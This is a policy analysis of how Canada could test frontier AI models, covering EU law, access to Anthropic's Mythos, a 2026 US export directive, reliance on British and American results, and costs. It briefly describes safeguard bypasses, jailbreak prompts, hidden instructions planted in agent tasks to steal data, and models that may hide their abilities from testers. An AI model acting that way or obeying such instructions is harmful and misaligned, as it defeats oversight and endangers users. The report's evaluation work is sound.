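The European Union is the only middle power, counting blocs, with strong legal powers to test general-purpose models, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model when the developer's documents don't show whether the model complies with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can demand access through the developer's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the testing. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict or withdraw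 the model.

No US agency has comparable testing powers under the June order, which is voluntary throughout. The Commission may therefore have the stronger right to a model that is already in use, but the US centre has the advantage of seeing models weeks earlier. The AI Act doesn't oblige a developer to hand over a model for testing before release. It also doesn't expressly promise a version with the safeguards off, although "other technical means" might be broad enough to cover one.

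The law also depends on the developer wanting to sell in Europe. A company can delay a model's release in the EU or not release it there at all. ENISA, which does not enforce the Act, had to negotiate for access to Mythos. It began testing Mythos 5 in September 2026 after months of talks, and still had no access to the newer Mythos 5.1, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

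Canada could copy the EU's law, but its market is less than a tenth the size of the EU's, so developers would find it easier to leave. Canada would probably have the most success demanding something the developer already supplied elsewhere. Neither Canada nor the EU can make a US company break US law, which became a practical problem in June.

### Canada's dealings with Anthropic

Canada's contact with Anthropic over Mythos began within days of the model's announcement in April 2026. A group that includes the Bank of Canada, the finance department and the big banks discussed the model on 10 April. Officials met the company on the evening of 13 April, and Solomon, the AI minister, met its executives the next day. *Canadian banks, regulators discussed Mythos AI, minister to meet with Anthropic* (Karadeglija, 2026) had reported that the minister's meeting was planned.

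Solomon expressed confidence that the government had robust protections, citing the abilities of the Canadian institute and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (the Cyber Centre), part of the Communications Security Establishment. Yet no Canadian department or company was on the Mythos access list. *Canada can withstand cybersecurity risks posed by Mythos, Solomon says* (Osman and Hemmadi, 2026) reports that he would not say whether he had asked for access. The UK institute had already tested the model, so for the moment Canada was relying on the UK's results.

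The government got access seven weeks later. On 2 June, Solomon confirmed that it had joined Project Glasswing and could use Mythos through the Cyber Centre, according to Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026). The version was Mythos Preview. In a statement quoted in BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*, he said it would help Canada's cyber defenders "better understand vulnerabilities, test systems responsibly" and better protect public services and critical infrastructure. He was referring to tests of Canada's own systems, and he announced no evaluation of the model and no role for the Canadian institute.

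It made sense to give the model to the Cyber Centre, which has the security clearances and the networks to defend. The institute may have learned something from its colleagues there, but its own ability to test a frontier model didn't obviously grow. BetaKit pointed out that Canada now relied on the will of a US company, and ten days later the US government turned out to matter just as much.

### The export directive of June 2026

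On Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before providing its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards for general use, had been available to the public for only a few days. Anthropic could not separate foreign from American users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. It told customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its other models would not be affected.

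The letter gave no details of the security concern. According to The Peak's *Anthropic model shutdown highlights Canadian tech risks*, another company, reportedly Amazon, had told US officials that it could get round Fable's safeguards against uses such as cyber attacks and biological weapons research. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, claimed that Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that nobody had found a general way round the safeguards, only a narrow one. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* (Rieger, 2026) reports the company's further argument that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Even a narrow bypass can be enough for a determined attacker, but testers have found ways round the safeguards of most models, so a government that acted on every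 such discovery would leave few models on sale.

The Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself as a controlled technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that to do so, the department relied on two powers, one over emerging technologies essential to national security and one over goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised companies that letting a foreigner use cloud software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power.

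One customer, the legal software start-up Legion, sued on 23 June because members of its development team in Canada had lost access to the models, according to SC Media UK. An institute that lost access in this way could not count on a court to restore it in time, because a lawsuit takes months and a pre-release test takes only days or weeks.

Commerce relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the organisations regaining access were American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The same day, another US developer announced that it was releasing its new models first to a small group whose membership it had shared with the government, at the government's request. On 30 June the department lifted the restrictions on both Anthropic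 models, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Foreign users regained access to Fable 5 the next day, with tighter safeguards. ITPro reports that Anthropic had offered the US government more early access to settle the dispute.

### Did Canada lose Mythos?

The order applied to Canadians, but Anthropic described it as covering Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Canada had Mythos Preview. Two American members of Glasswing, the network equipment maker Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, confirmed that they still had the preview, according to TNW's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. ENISA, which Anthropic had invited to join Glasswing but which had not yet started, learned on a Friday in June that it would not get access.

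The Cyber Centre was a foreign government body, like ENISA, but it already had the model, like Cisco. Defense One (2026) reports that even some NSA analysts were due to lose access to Mythos in June, though the agency might keep earlier versions under existing arrangements. Perhaps existing arrangements protected Canada's access in the same way. Anthropic didn't explain how it decided who kept the preview, and it's unclear from news coverage of the shutdown whether Canada did.

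It is also unclear what access Canada has had since. McLauchlan said in July that the federal government had received Mythos Preview before the ban and that Washington had then lifted the restrictions. Lifting them removed the legal obstacle, but it doesn't show that the Cyber Centre is using the model or that Canada has received Mythos 5 or 5.1. The government may prefer not to disclose its cyber defenders' tools, in which case the public can't count this access as part of Canada's testing capacity.

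In June, with the directive still in force, the leaders of the cyber agencies in the Five Eyes, Canada's closest intelligence partnership (with the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand), jointly urged organisations to strengthen their defences before an incident became a major crisis. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) repeated the call on 24 June. The timing was awkward because the United States was asking its allies to prepare for attacks with frontier AI while requiring a licence before they could use the newest American models for defence.

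### Did the UK institute keep its access?

The UK institute kept some access. Before June, Britain had the only foreign government with access to Mythos Preview. It is unclear from accounts of the directive what happened to the institute's access during the 18 days of controls. The institute later published an account of Mythos 5's unsanctioned behaviour in tests, so it must have worked with that model at some point over the summer.

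The Financial Times reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to the UK institute. It said no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable US organisations had received this one. Anthropic gave no reason. The British government said the institute was still working with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week.

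British officials told the paper that they feared a wider protectionist turn among US developers. Another possible explanation is the halt to external cyber evaluations, which probably overlapped with part of the period when the institute would normally have tested the model. But if American testers did get Mythos 5.1 early, the halt can't be the only reason. TNW reasonably cautions that a single withheld model could be an exception, and that the next Anthropic launch would be a better test of whether the policy had changed.

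OpenAI has continued to provide models to the institute, whose Zero Energy results, published in December, were for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute's access now seems to vary by developer, which puts it in a weaker position than it had in the spring. It can still produce excellent work, but it can no longer assume that it will have tested the most capable model available.

### Does skill earn access?

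One argument for building a strong testing institute is that developers will bring their models to people who can find real problems in them. Developers get warning of weaknesses before criminals find them, and a report that customers may trust more than the company's own. The best evidence for this argument is the UK institute, which has the necessary staff and test ranges and got Mythos Preview almost two months before Canada did. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks the UK institute has more overall capacity than the US centre.

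Britain is also one of America's closest allies, though, so the alliance could explain its early access just as well as the UK institute's skill in evaluating models. The other cases help a little to distinguish these explanations. Such skill was clearly not a condition of entry, since the June expansion of Glasswing added many countries, few of which have anything like the UK institute's experience. Australia got the model through its signals intelligence agency and Canada through the Cyber Centre.

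Alliances don't explain the list very well either, since it reportedly included Switzerland, which is neutral, and India, which has no defence treaty with the United States. Anthropic's stated reasons had more to do with who runs power grids and who maintains widely used software. Those members could fix flaws that would otherwise make a wider release of the model dangerous, and Anthropic wanted to sell Mythos-class models to all its customers within weeks. Sceptics saw the expansion as partly a sales campaign, because the company had confidentially filed to go public the day before. Safety and commercial motives would have led Anthropic to choose much the same members, so it's impossible to tell from the list which mattered more.

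The directive then disrupted all of this because it applied to every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. Being an ally was not enough for an exemption, so a Canadian cyber defender was in the same position as a Chinese one. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the order came with no published criteria and, at first, no exception for allies. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

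The Mythos 5.1 episode is hard to reconcile with the claim that access goes to the most skilled testers. If the Financial Times is right, Anthropic gave the model to American testers but not to the institute that Brundage rates more highly. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, calls this "just the start". He thinks Washington increasingly treats its AI lead as a security asset and could see a British-led network of testers as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He calls any UK strategy that relies on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious". That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from one withheld model, when OpenAI had supplied a more closely watched one days earlier. But his explanation fits the June order and the directive better than the claim about skill does.

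Preston Byrne, a lawyer, blamed Britain's regulation of online speech instead. He offered no evidence that this regulation influenced Anthropic. If he were right, Canada would have reason to worry, because it is preparing its own online safety law.

A government's access to a model probably depends first on the US government's consent and second on the developer's interests, with the tester's skill improving its chances once both are in place. Nearly all the evidence comes from one developer in one unusual year, so this could change quickly. A better Canadian institute would be a more attractive partner for OpenAI or Anthropic, but it would have made no difference on 12 June.

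### Can a government secure its access?

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, responded to the directive by calling for "redundancy" and "diversification" in the AI models that countries use for security and critical systems (Hemmadi, 2026, *U.S. controls on Anthropic show need for AI alternatives, not reliance*). That is good advice for a department that needs a working chatbot, but it helps a tester much less. A hospital that loses Fable 5 can switch to another company's model, whereas an institute that wants to know whether Mythos can break into the hospital's network has to test Mythos.

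Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argues that a testing body "has no teeth" as long as developers can choose whether to submit their models, and he wants governments to make independent testing compulsory. A law like the EU's would deal with a reluctant developer but not with an export order, because a developer facing contradictory demands would very likely obey its own government.

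Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other. Commercial contracts offer little protection, because a supplier that obeys a legal order to withdraw a model usually owes its customers nothing. They acknowledge that allies trust such promises only so far. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States.

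A guarantee for testers could be much narrower than one for all users, and so easier for Washington to grant. It might cover a few cleared staff at a named institute, working in a secure facility on models that the US centre was already testing. The exemption of 26 June shows that the Commerce Department can write terms for chosen organisations, including their foreign employees, within two weeks. Canada would have to ask for such terms before the next order and name an institute with staff ready to test the models.

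## How far can a country rely on its partners' results?

A government without early access to a model can still read the results published by a government that has it. When the UK institute published its findings on Mythos Preview in April 2026, Canadian officials could read them for free, seven weeks before Canada had the model. Canada could keep relying on its partners' results, and the arguments for doing so are stronger than they may seem.

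### The case for reliance

An AI model is software, so a dangerous ability that testers find in London exists in Ottawa too. If they show that a model can take over a simulated company network, Canada doesn't have to repeat the test to know that it can. Evidence about school reforms is less transferable, because a reform that worked in England may fail in Ontario.

The British and American bodies also have a long head start. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of testing frontier models, starting in November 2023, and both bodies have tested models before release. A new Canadian team would probably spend its first years learning to reproduce results its partners had already published.

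Repeated testing takes up developers' time as well. Thurnherr (2025) argues in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that when institutes use similar methods, companies avoid conflicting demands and have more time for safety work. If each of the twenty middle powers that Schwab and colleagues studied wanted two weeks alone with an unreleased model, the last would finish about nine months after the first began. They could all test at once, but then twenty more governments would hold secrets that might leak.

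These arguments apply fully only when the partner finds a problem, because a test that finds none may just have been too weak.

### What the Kimi K3 assessment gave everyone

The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 shows how much a country can get without testing a model itself. The two agencies published their results on 23 July 2026, so every government had a warning four days before Moonshot AI's promised deadline for releasing the weights. Moonshot later released them under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

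The agencies used "The Last Ones" and ExploitBench, Carnegie Mellon University's test of attacks on browser software. ExploitBench gives a model credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program, through reading and writing its memory at will, to running any code on the machine. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top US models averaged 76.2%, as Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at cyber tasks.

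UK AISI and CAISI also placed the models on a common scale. They adapted item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate each task's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of successes and failures. Every 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with an even chance at a task would solve it about 91% of the time if it scored 400 points higher.

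The agencies called the results preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. Kimi K3's place on the scale therefore depends on ExploitBench alone, which has 41 tasks, while the other models' scores draw on more tasks and more kinds of cyber work. Kimi K3 failed to run its own code on the target machine in all 41 tasks, but that is a small sample. If the tasks were typical, a model that succeeded 7% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of failing all of them.

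The agencies also switched off the US models' safeguards for this comparison, so their scores show the most those models can do. The public versions refuse much of this work, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal who can't get past the filters on a stronger US model might therefore find Kimi K3 more useful, despite its lower scores.

The assessment gave defenders in Ottawa enough to act on. It showed that a model anyone would soon be able to download could, at least sometimes, take over a small, weakly defended company network once someone had given it initial access. The Cyber Centre did not need its own cyber range to pass on that warning.

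The information soon went out of date, however. On 24 October Moonshot announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it had reduced the new model's ability to carry out cyber attacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). This is the developer's own claim, and it also plans to publish the model's weights. A country without testers has to wait for a partner to check the claim, and the partner may have more urgent work.

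### How to read a borrowed result

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's one published piece of guidance, *What information should AI evaluators share?* (July 2026), deals with this problem. It belongs to a series by members of the Network and advises evaluators to be as open as they safely can. They should state what question the test was meant to answer, how they measured the result, and which model version and settings they used. They should also disclose the uncertainty in their scores and any relationship with the developer.

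The institute especially insists on confidence intervals, the ranges in which a score might fall if the evaluator repeated the test with similar questions. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%, so if another model scores 87, a minister could easily mistake chance for greater ability.

The Kimi K3 assessment does fairly well by these standards. The agencies gave confidence intervals, described the limits of both tests and disclosed that they had switched off the US models' safeguards. But they did not name the leading US models in the comparison, so a Canadian reader can't tell which models the 76.2% refers to. They also did not publish step-by-step records of the attempts, which another institute would need to work out why Kimi K3 usually stalled.

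A sceptical reader would also note that the US centre belongs to a department that promotes American industry, and that the results favoured American models. But the British took part and ExploitBench is public, so this is no reason to dismiss the results. Now that Kimi K3's weights are out, an institute with enough computing power could run the model on the same 41 flaws and compare the scores. Even one such check would help Canada judge how far to trust the next assessment.

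The Canadian institute advises withholding test questions about weapons or cyber attacks, and methods of getting round a model's safeguards, because they would help criminals. It also recommends keeping part of any test set private, because developers may otherwise train later models on the questions, deliberately or not, making the scores much less meaningful. It proposes giving the public a general description, trusted governments more detail, and the developer everything it needs to fix the problem. It counts members of the Network among the trusted governments, which would benefit Canada.

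### What partners keep to themselves

Thurnherr is more cautious about the Network. The paper covers what the British and American institutes would gain or lose by sharing different kinds of information with the other members, including whether the information could contain a company's secrets and whether a leak could help someone build a more capable model or misuse an existing one. Thurnherr would share information that raises neither worry with all members by default. The clearest cases are test software, standards for evaluations and risk management, definitions of an AI incident, and lessons about running an institute.

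A "gray area" covers unfinished research, forecasts of what future models will do, detailed test methods, and test results shared after a model's release. An institute has to decide case by case whether to share such results, because the details could annoy the developer or help an attacker find weaknesses.

Thurnherr would withhold test results on unreleased models from the Network, along with access to those models, companies' technical secrets and reports of cyber incidents at AI companies. Developers cooperate voluntarily, so an institute that passed on their secrets might not be given any more. Thurnherr's answer on whether to share a test result changes from "probably not" to "perhaps" on the day the model is released. A country that depends on the Network would learn of a dangerous new ability at about the same time as the people who might misuse it.

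The paper allows that an institute might share such information with one trusted ally but not with the whole group. Canada's separate agreement with Britain may therefore be more valuable than its membership in the Network.

The scheme is one researcher's tentative proposal, and its ratings of risk and benefit are judgements about broad categories. Neither institute is known to follow it. Thurnherr also warned that it would need frequent revision, partly because the two institutes might lose their privileged access to information. If Anthropic did withhold Mythos 5.1 from the British institute in September 2026, that institute has begun to lose its access and may have no results on the model to share with allies.

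### The agreements between Canada and Britain

Canada and Britain announced a partnership on AI safety in May 2024, six months before the Canadian institute opened. The *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), describes plans to exchange staff and share computing power. The two governments renewed the partnership on 13 October 2026 with different priorities, set out in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

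| Subject | May 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Create ways to share testing expertise | Hold regular exchanges on frontier models' abilities, new risks and test methods; use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports |
| Staff | Put measures in place for exchanges and secondments | Explore staff exchanges |
| Evaluations | Support each other's existing testing | Explore coordinated evaluations |
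| Computing | Share resources, including the UK institute's priority access to a British research facility | Not mentioned |
| Standards | Exchange information regularly | Work together on compatible standards |
| Legal form | Work towards a memorandum of understanding | Not mentioned |

In 2026 the two sides firmly committed to regular exchanges, better information-sharing and work on standards. They set no dates, budgets or minimum amount of information to share, so it would be hard to show that either side had broken these commitments. They agreed only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, which would do the most to build Canadian skill.

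The wording on staff is weaker than in 2024, when the two governments committed to putting measures in place. They may have arranged some secondments and found them less useful than expected, or not much may have happened. Neither government has published an account of what the first agreement achieved.

The link to the Five Eyes is probably the most useful new item for a country that relies on others. Five Eyes members already exchange secret intelligence, so they have the cleared staff and secure systems that Thurnherr's most sensitive category would require. But they exchange it through intelligence and cyber agencies, so a report on a dangerous model might reach the Cyber Centre and not the Canadian institute, unless the government arranges for the two to share it. The published agreement also doesn't commit Britain to giving Canada results before a model's release, and developers might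 object if it did.

### The Network's joint tests

Joint tests let a country take part in an evaluation instead of just reading about it. The Network has published reports on three, which clearly show the limits of relying on partners' results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses these reports to work out what each member did.

The United States, Britain and Singapore did most of the work on the November 2024 pilot. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, on three existing sets of questions. The Americans ran one of these in 14 languages and found that the model did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba. Other members contributed advice, but the report doesn't describe what Canada did.

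Singapore led the multilingual test that followed in February 2025. It used two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, neither of which was at the frontier even then. The members started with 699 English prompts about privacy, copyright, violent crime, other crime and jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules). They translated these, in full or in part, into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Singapore ran the models on its own test software, Moonshot, which is unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

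A third model then judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language checked its ratings. By the human ratings, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that safeguards in other languages were generally slightly weaker than in English. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of those prompts acceptably. On privacy, though, both models did worse in English than in their best other language.

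The findings about the automated judge matter more for anyone who wants to use a partner's scores. The judge's ratings differed from those of the human checkers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. Often the model opened with a warning but then helped anyway, and the judge's rating gave too much weight to the warning. An institute that relied on the judge alone would have overestimated how safe these answers were.

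Canada translated the Cantonese and Farsi prompts, checked the answers and wrote the analysis for both languages. The Canadian team judged the models reasonably safe in Cantonese. But it had tested only 148 prompts, all on private or sensitive information and copyright. None covered jailbreaking, where safeguards were weakest in other languages. A reader who saw only the conclusion would think the models safer than the evidence shows.

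The team also found a problem that a foreign tester would have missed. One prompt treated a request involving T. S. Eliot's poem "The Waste Land" as a possible breach of copyright. The poem's copyright had expired in Canada on 1 January 2016, so helping with the request would not have been a breach there. The example is trivial, but the same problem could arise with questions about elections, medicines or firearms, where the law also differs between countries.

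In the part of the July 2025 agent test that Singapore led, two unnamed models had to carry out 158 tasks in nine languages using simulated tools such as email and file systems. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of danger. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file that the model had to read contained hidden instructions to steal data or money. The rest were innocent requests that a careless agent could handle badly, for instance by emailing private information to a different person with the same name. A model passed if it avoided the harm, but refusing an innocent task counted as a failure.

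Britain led a separate part on cybersecurity, and Canada contributed to the analysis there.

Automated judging was even less reliable for agents than for single answers. Depending on the judge, it disagreed with people in 15% to 41% of cases, and the disagreement was usually greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. This may be because a judge has to follow a series of actions to decide whether an agent did harm.

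Adan and colleagues found that only two of the ten members, Canada and Kenya, have no documented role in running a model in any of the three joint tests. Australia ran its own tests in both later exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU did so in the agent test. Canada's documented work is translation, checking and analysis, which puts it at the low end of involvement in joint testing. The published reports may leave out some of the work, and it is unclear from them whether Canada chose its role or was given it.

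These exercises cover only a little of what Canada would want to know about its own population. They included French, but France did the checking, and Canadian French differs in vocabulary and slang. They included no Indigenous language of Canada. No one tested the models on Canadian government networks, because cyber ranges imitate a typical company. Canada can use the British result to judge how dangerous a model is in general, but probably only Canadians would test it against the systems that pay Canadian pensions.

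### When a partner's priorities change

A country that relies on its partners' tests also relies on their choice of what to test. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also directed it to assess foreign AI systems and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

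Canada shares the American centre's interest in cyber attacks and weapons, so some of the centre's work remains as useful to Canada as before. The centre's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model from November 2025, illustrates the change of emphasis. It tested the model's abilities in cyber, software engineering, science and mathematics, and reported that it was the most capable Chinese model but still behind the leading American ones. That comparison is more useful to a government that wants to know which country leads in AI than to one that worries about cloned voices or what a chatbot tells a disturbed teenager. The centre would also be an awkward source of evidence for a Canadian law on American chatbots, because it has orders to resist such laws.

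The American role in the joint tests shrank over the same period. The United States helped lead the pilot in November 2024, only commented on the cyber analysis in February 2025, and took no part in July. The decline began before the renaming, so the new name can't fully explain it. The United States is still in the Network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* presents the members' agreed practices for automated testing under the Network's new name, which no longer contains the word "safety". The US centre also tested Kimi K3 with the British in 2026, so it apparently still cooperates readily when the work fits its priorities.

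Politics can also interrupt cooperation. The export directive of June 2026 made no exception for allies at first, and Canada's trade rupture with the United States that year gave Ottawa another reason to worry. At a meeting at the British High Commission in Ottawa, AI policy specialists said privately that they feared the United States was not a "good-faith actor" on AI safety, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. They spoke anonymously, so it's hard to know how much weight to give their views.

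There is no public sign that the trade dispute has changed what American testers share with Canada. Canada can read any published results regardless, but Washington could stop sending confidential ones without announcing it, and Canada might not find out what it had missed. Britain is the more dependable partner at present, but it too has changed its institute's name, from "safety" to "security", and a future British government could narrow the work further.

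### How much would a second test add?

An invented example shows what Canada could gain by retesting a model after a trusted partner has found nothing dangerous in it. In the example, 100 of 1,000 new models are dangerous. The partner's test misses 30% of the dangerous models and correctly clears 95% of the safe ones.

The partner therefore clears 30 dangerous models and 855 safe ones. The chance that a cleared model is dangerous is

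0.10 × 0.30 ÷ (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 3.4%.

Canada now tests the cleared models itself. Its test is worse than the partner's, missing 40% of dangerous models, though it also clears 95% of safe ones. If the two tests are independent, meaning that Canada's is no more likely to miss a dangerous model that the partner's missed, Canada's test catches 18 of the 30 dangerous models that the partner cleared.

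| Invented example | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance that a model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Cleared by the partner | 30 | 855 | 3.4% |
| Also cleared by an independent Canadian test | 12 | 812 | 1.5% |
| Also cleared by a Canadian test with all the same errors | 30 | 855 | 3.4% |

So a weaker test more than halves the remaining risk if its mistakes differ from the partner's. A test that repeats all the partner's mistakes clears the same 885 models and adds nothing, however carefully Canada runs it. Real tests would usually fall in between. For example, if Canada's test caught only nine of the 30, the risk would fall to about 2.5%.

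The second test flags the 18 dangerous models but also about 43 safe ones, so roughly seven in ten of its alarms would be false. Canada would need people who could investigate the alarms before the government warned anybody. If the institute kept contradicting the British and turning out to be wrong, people would soon stop listening to it.

Two institutes can easily make the same mistakes. If both use the UK institute's Inspect software with the same tasks, instructions and token limit, a model that fails for lack of computing power in London will also fail in Ottawa. In the multilingual test, Australia and Japan repeated some of Singapore's runs with nearly the same settings. This was a good way to check whether the computing setup had affected the results, but not to detect a badly written prompt. The Kimi K3 assessment carries two governments' names but counts as one test because it was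 a joint evaluation. Thurnherr acknowledges that too much sharing could leave every institute using the same flawed methods.

One way to make a test different is to change its language. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a small experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, an older open-weight model. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English. When the researchers put the same requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, it gave 35 unsafe answers out of 375, or 9.3%. They used machine translation and an automated judge, so the exact rate is doubtful, especially since such judges did badly in the Network's tests. Still, a partner that tested only in English would have reported no unsafe answers.

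Canada could apply the same idea without competing with the British at what they do best. It could test safeguards in Canadian French and Inuktitut or, on a few important tasks, give a model far more computing power than the UK institute usually allows. Neither would help much if a model recognised every test and hid its abilities, because all the institutes would then make the same mistake.

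## What does testing cost in money, staff and computing?

In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre put the cost of a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company network at about £65, Woodward and Rogoyski report. The UK institute's estimate of $85 for a 100-million-token attempt is nearly the same after conversion, so both figures probably cover only the use of the model. At that price Canada could afford thousands of attempts a year. Most of the expense is paying the people who design the test, keep the model contained and interpret the results.

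### Building a test and replacing it

The UK institute spent five months on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. The team's size is unclear, but the institute's pay scales allow a rough estimate of the cost. Five mid-level specialists working full time for five months would cost about £270,000 in pay and pensions. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra, at the median price of $168 per run, cost about $2,000. Even with a team half that size, designing the range would have cost more than fifty times as much as running one model through it.

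A government can buy some of this work. The US security company that helped with Zero Energy sells dozens of ready-made scenarios and hosts the simulated networks for its customers, according to SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*. A government new to testing could probably start much sooner this way than by building its own network. But if AI developers can buy the same scenario and practise on it, a high score is weaker evidence of a model's ability.

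Some tests also need a human baseline, which is the time skilled people take to do the same task under the same conditions. Without one, a claim that a model can do "eight hours of expert work" depends on a guess. AISI's figure of 20 hours for "The Last Ones" is an estimate. Paying five specialists to attempt the range, at an assumed £100 an hour, would have cost £10,000, and more if some of them had given up, because an abandoned attempt doesn't show how long the task takes. None of the five could have repeated the test later, since they would have known the route.

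A baseline lasts as long as its task, so the institute would pay for it once and use it for every later model. A small institute can often manage with an estimate. Whether an expert would need 15 hours or 25 matters little if the question is whether a model can take over the network at all.

Tests quickly become outdated. The UK institute's shorter cyber tests are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a program to find hidden text. According to AISI, no model could complete an expert-level puzzle before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. The Zero Energy test was outdated after one use, so an institute that wants to measure the best models needs a permanent team to design new tests.

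Even after closed models had solved "The Last Ones", it could still show how far Kimi K3 was behind them. A country that tested mainly open-weight models could therefore use last year's ranges and save much of the cost of new ones. It would need a partner willing to lend them, and it would risk repeating work the partner had already done.

### Paying for model use and computing

A full year of testing costs much more than £65, but still not a great deal. An institute that tested 20 models a year on three cyber ranges, with ten attempts at each, would spend about $100,000 at $168 an attempt. That would be a busy schedule, given that the UK institute tested more than 30 models in its first two years, according to hey.paris, a blog that compared the institute with Australia's plans.

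The shorter tests could cost more because there are so many. In its April 2026 comparison, AISI gave each model five tries at a task, with up to 50 million tokens per try. If Canada's institute had 100 such tasks and paid the same per token as in the $85 attempts, it would spend at most $21,000 on each model and $425,000 on all 20. The year's bill would then be about $525,000, or C$740,000 at an assumed C$1.40 to the US dollar. Many tries would end early, which would lower the bill. But it would be unwise to budget for much less, because the newest models may charge more per token and models often do better when they can use more tokens.

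To test open-weight models, the tester has to pay for machines to run them on. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes, so the institute would need at least two to run one copy. Renting them for a few weeks at a time makes more sense than buying machines that would sit idle between releases.

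The UK institute has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, according to the AI Security Institute's *About* page. Other researchers also use these facilities, and the institute doesn't pay for them from its own budget. Canada's 2024 AI package also paid for computing infrastructure, so the government could give its institute priority there at little extra cost, although other users would have to wait.

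Developers sometimes pay for others' use of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in credits for a new British laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Credits suit this laboratory, which is separate from the UK institute, because it will use the models as tools. A tester that accepted credits would depend on the companies it was testing. Canada could avoid that dependence by paying for its own model use, which would cost less than C$1 million a year.

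### What Inspect saves

An evaluation in Inspect, the UK institute's test software, has three main parts: a set of tasks, a "solver" that gives the model each task and lets it use tools, and a "scorer" that marks the result. Inspect can connect to many developers' models, run a model's commands in a sandbox and record each step for people to check later. It comes with more than 100 ready-made evaluations, and its licence lets anyone use and change the code free of charge, as hey.paris explains.

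A new team can use Inspect to repeat a published test soon after it starts work. If writing similar software would have taken three engineers a year, using Inspect saves Canada about C$600,000 at the start. It also saves some of the later cost of updating the software as developers change their products.

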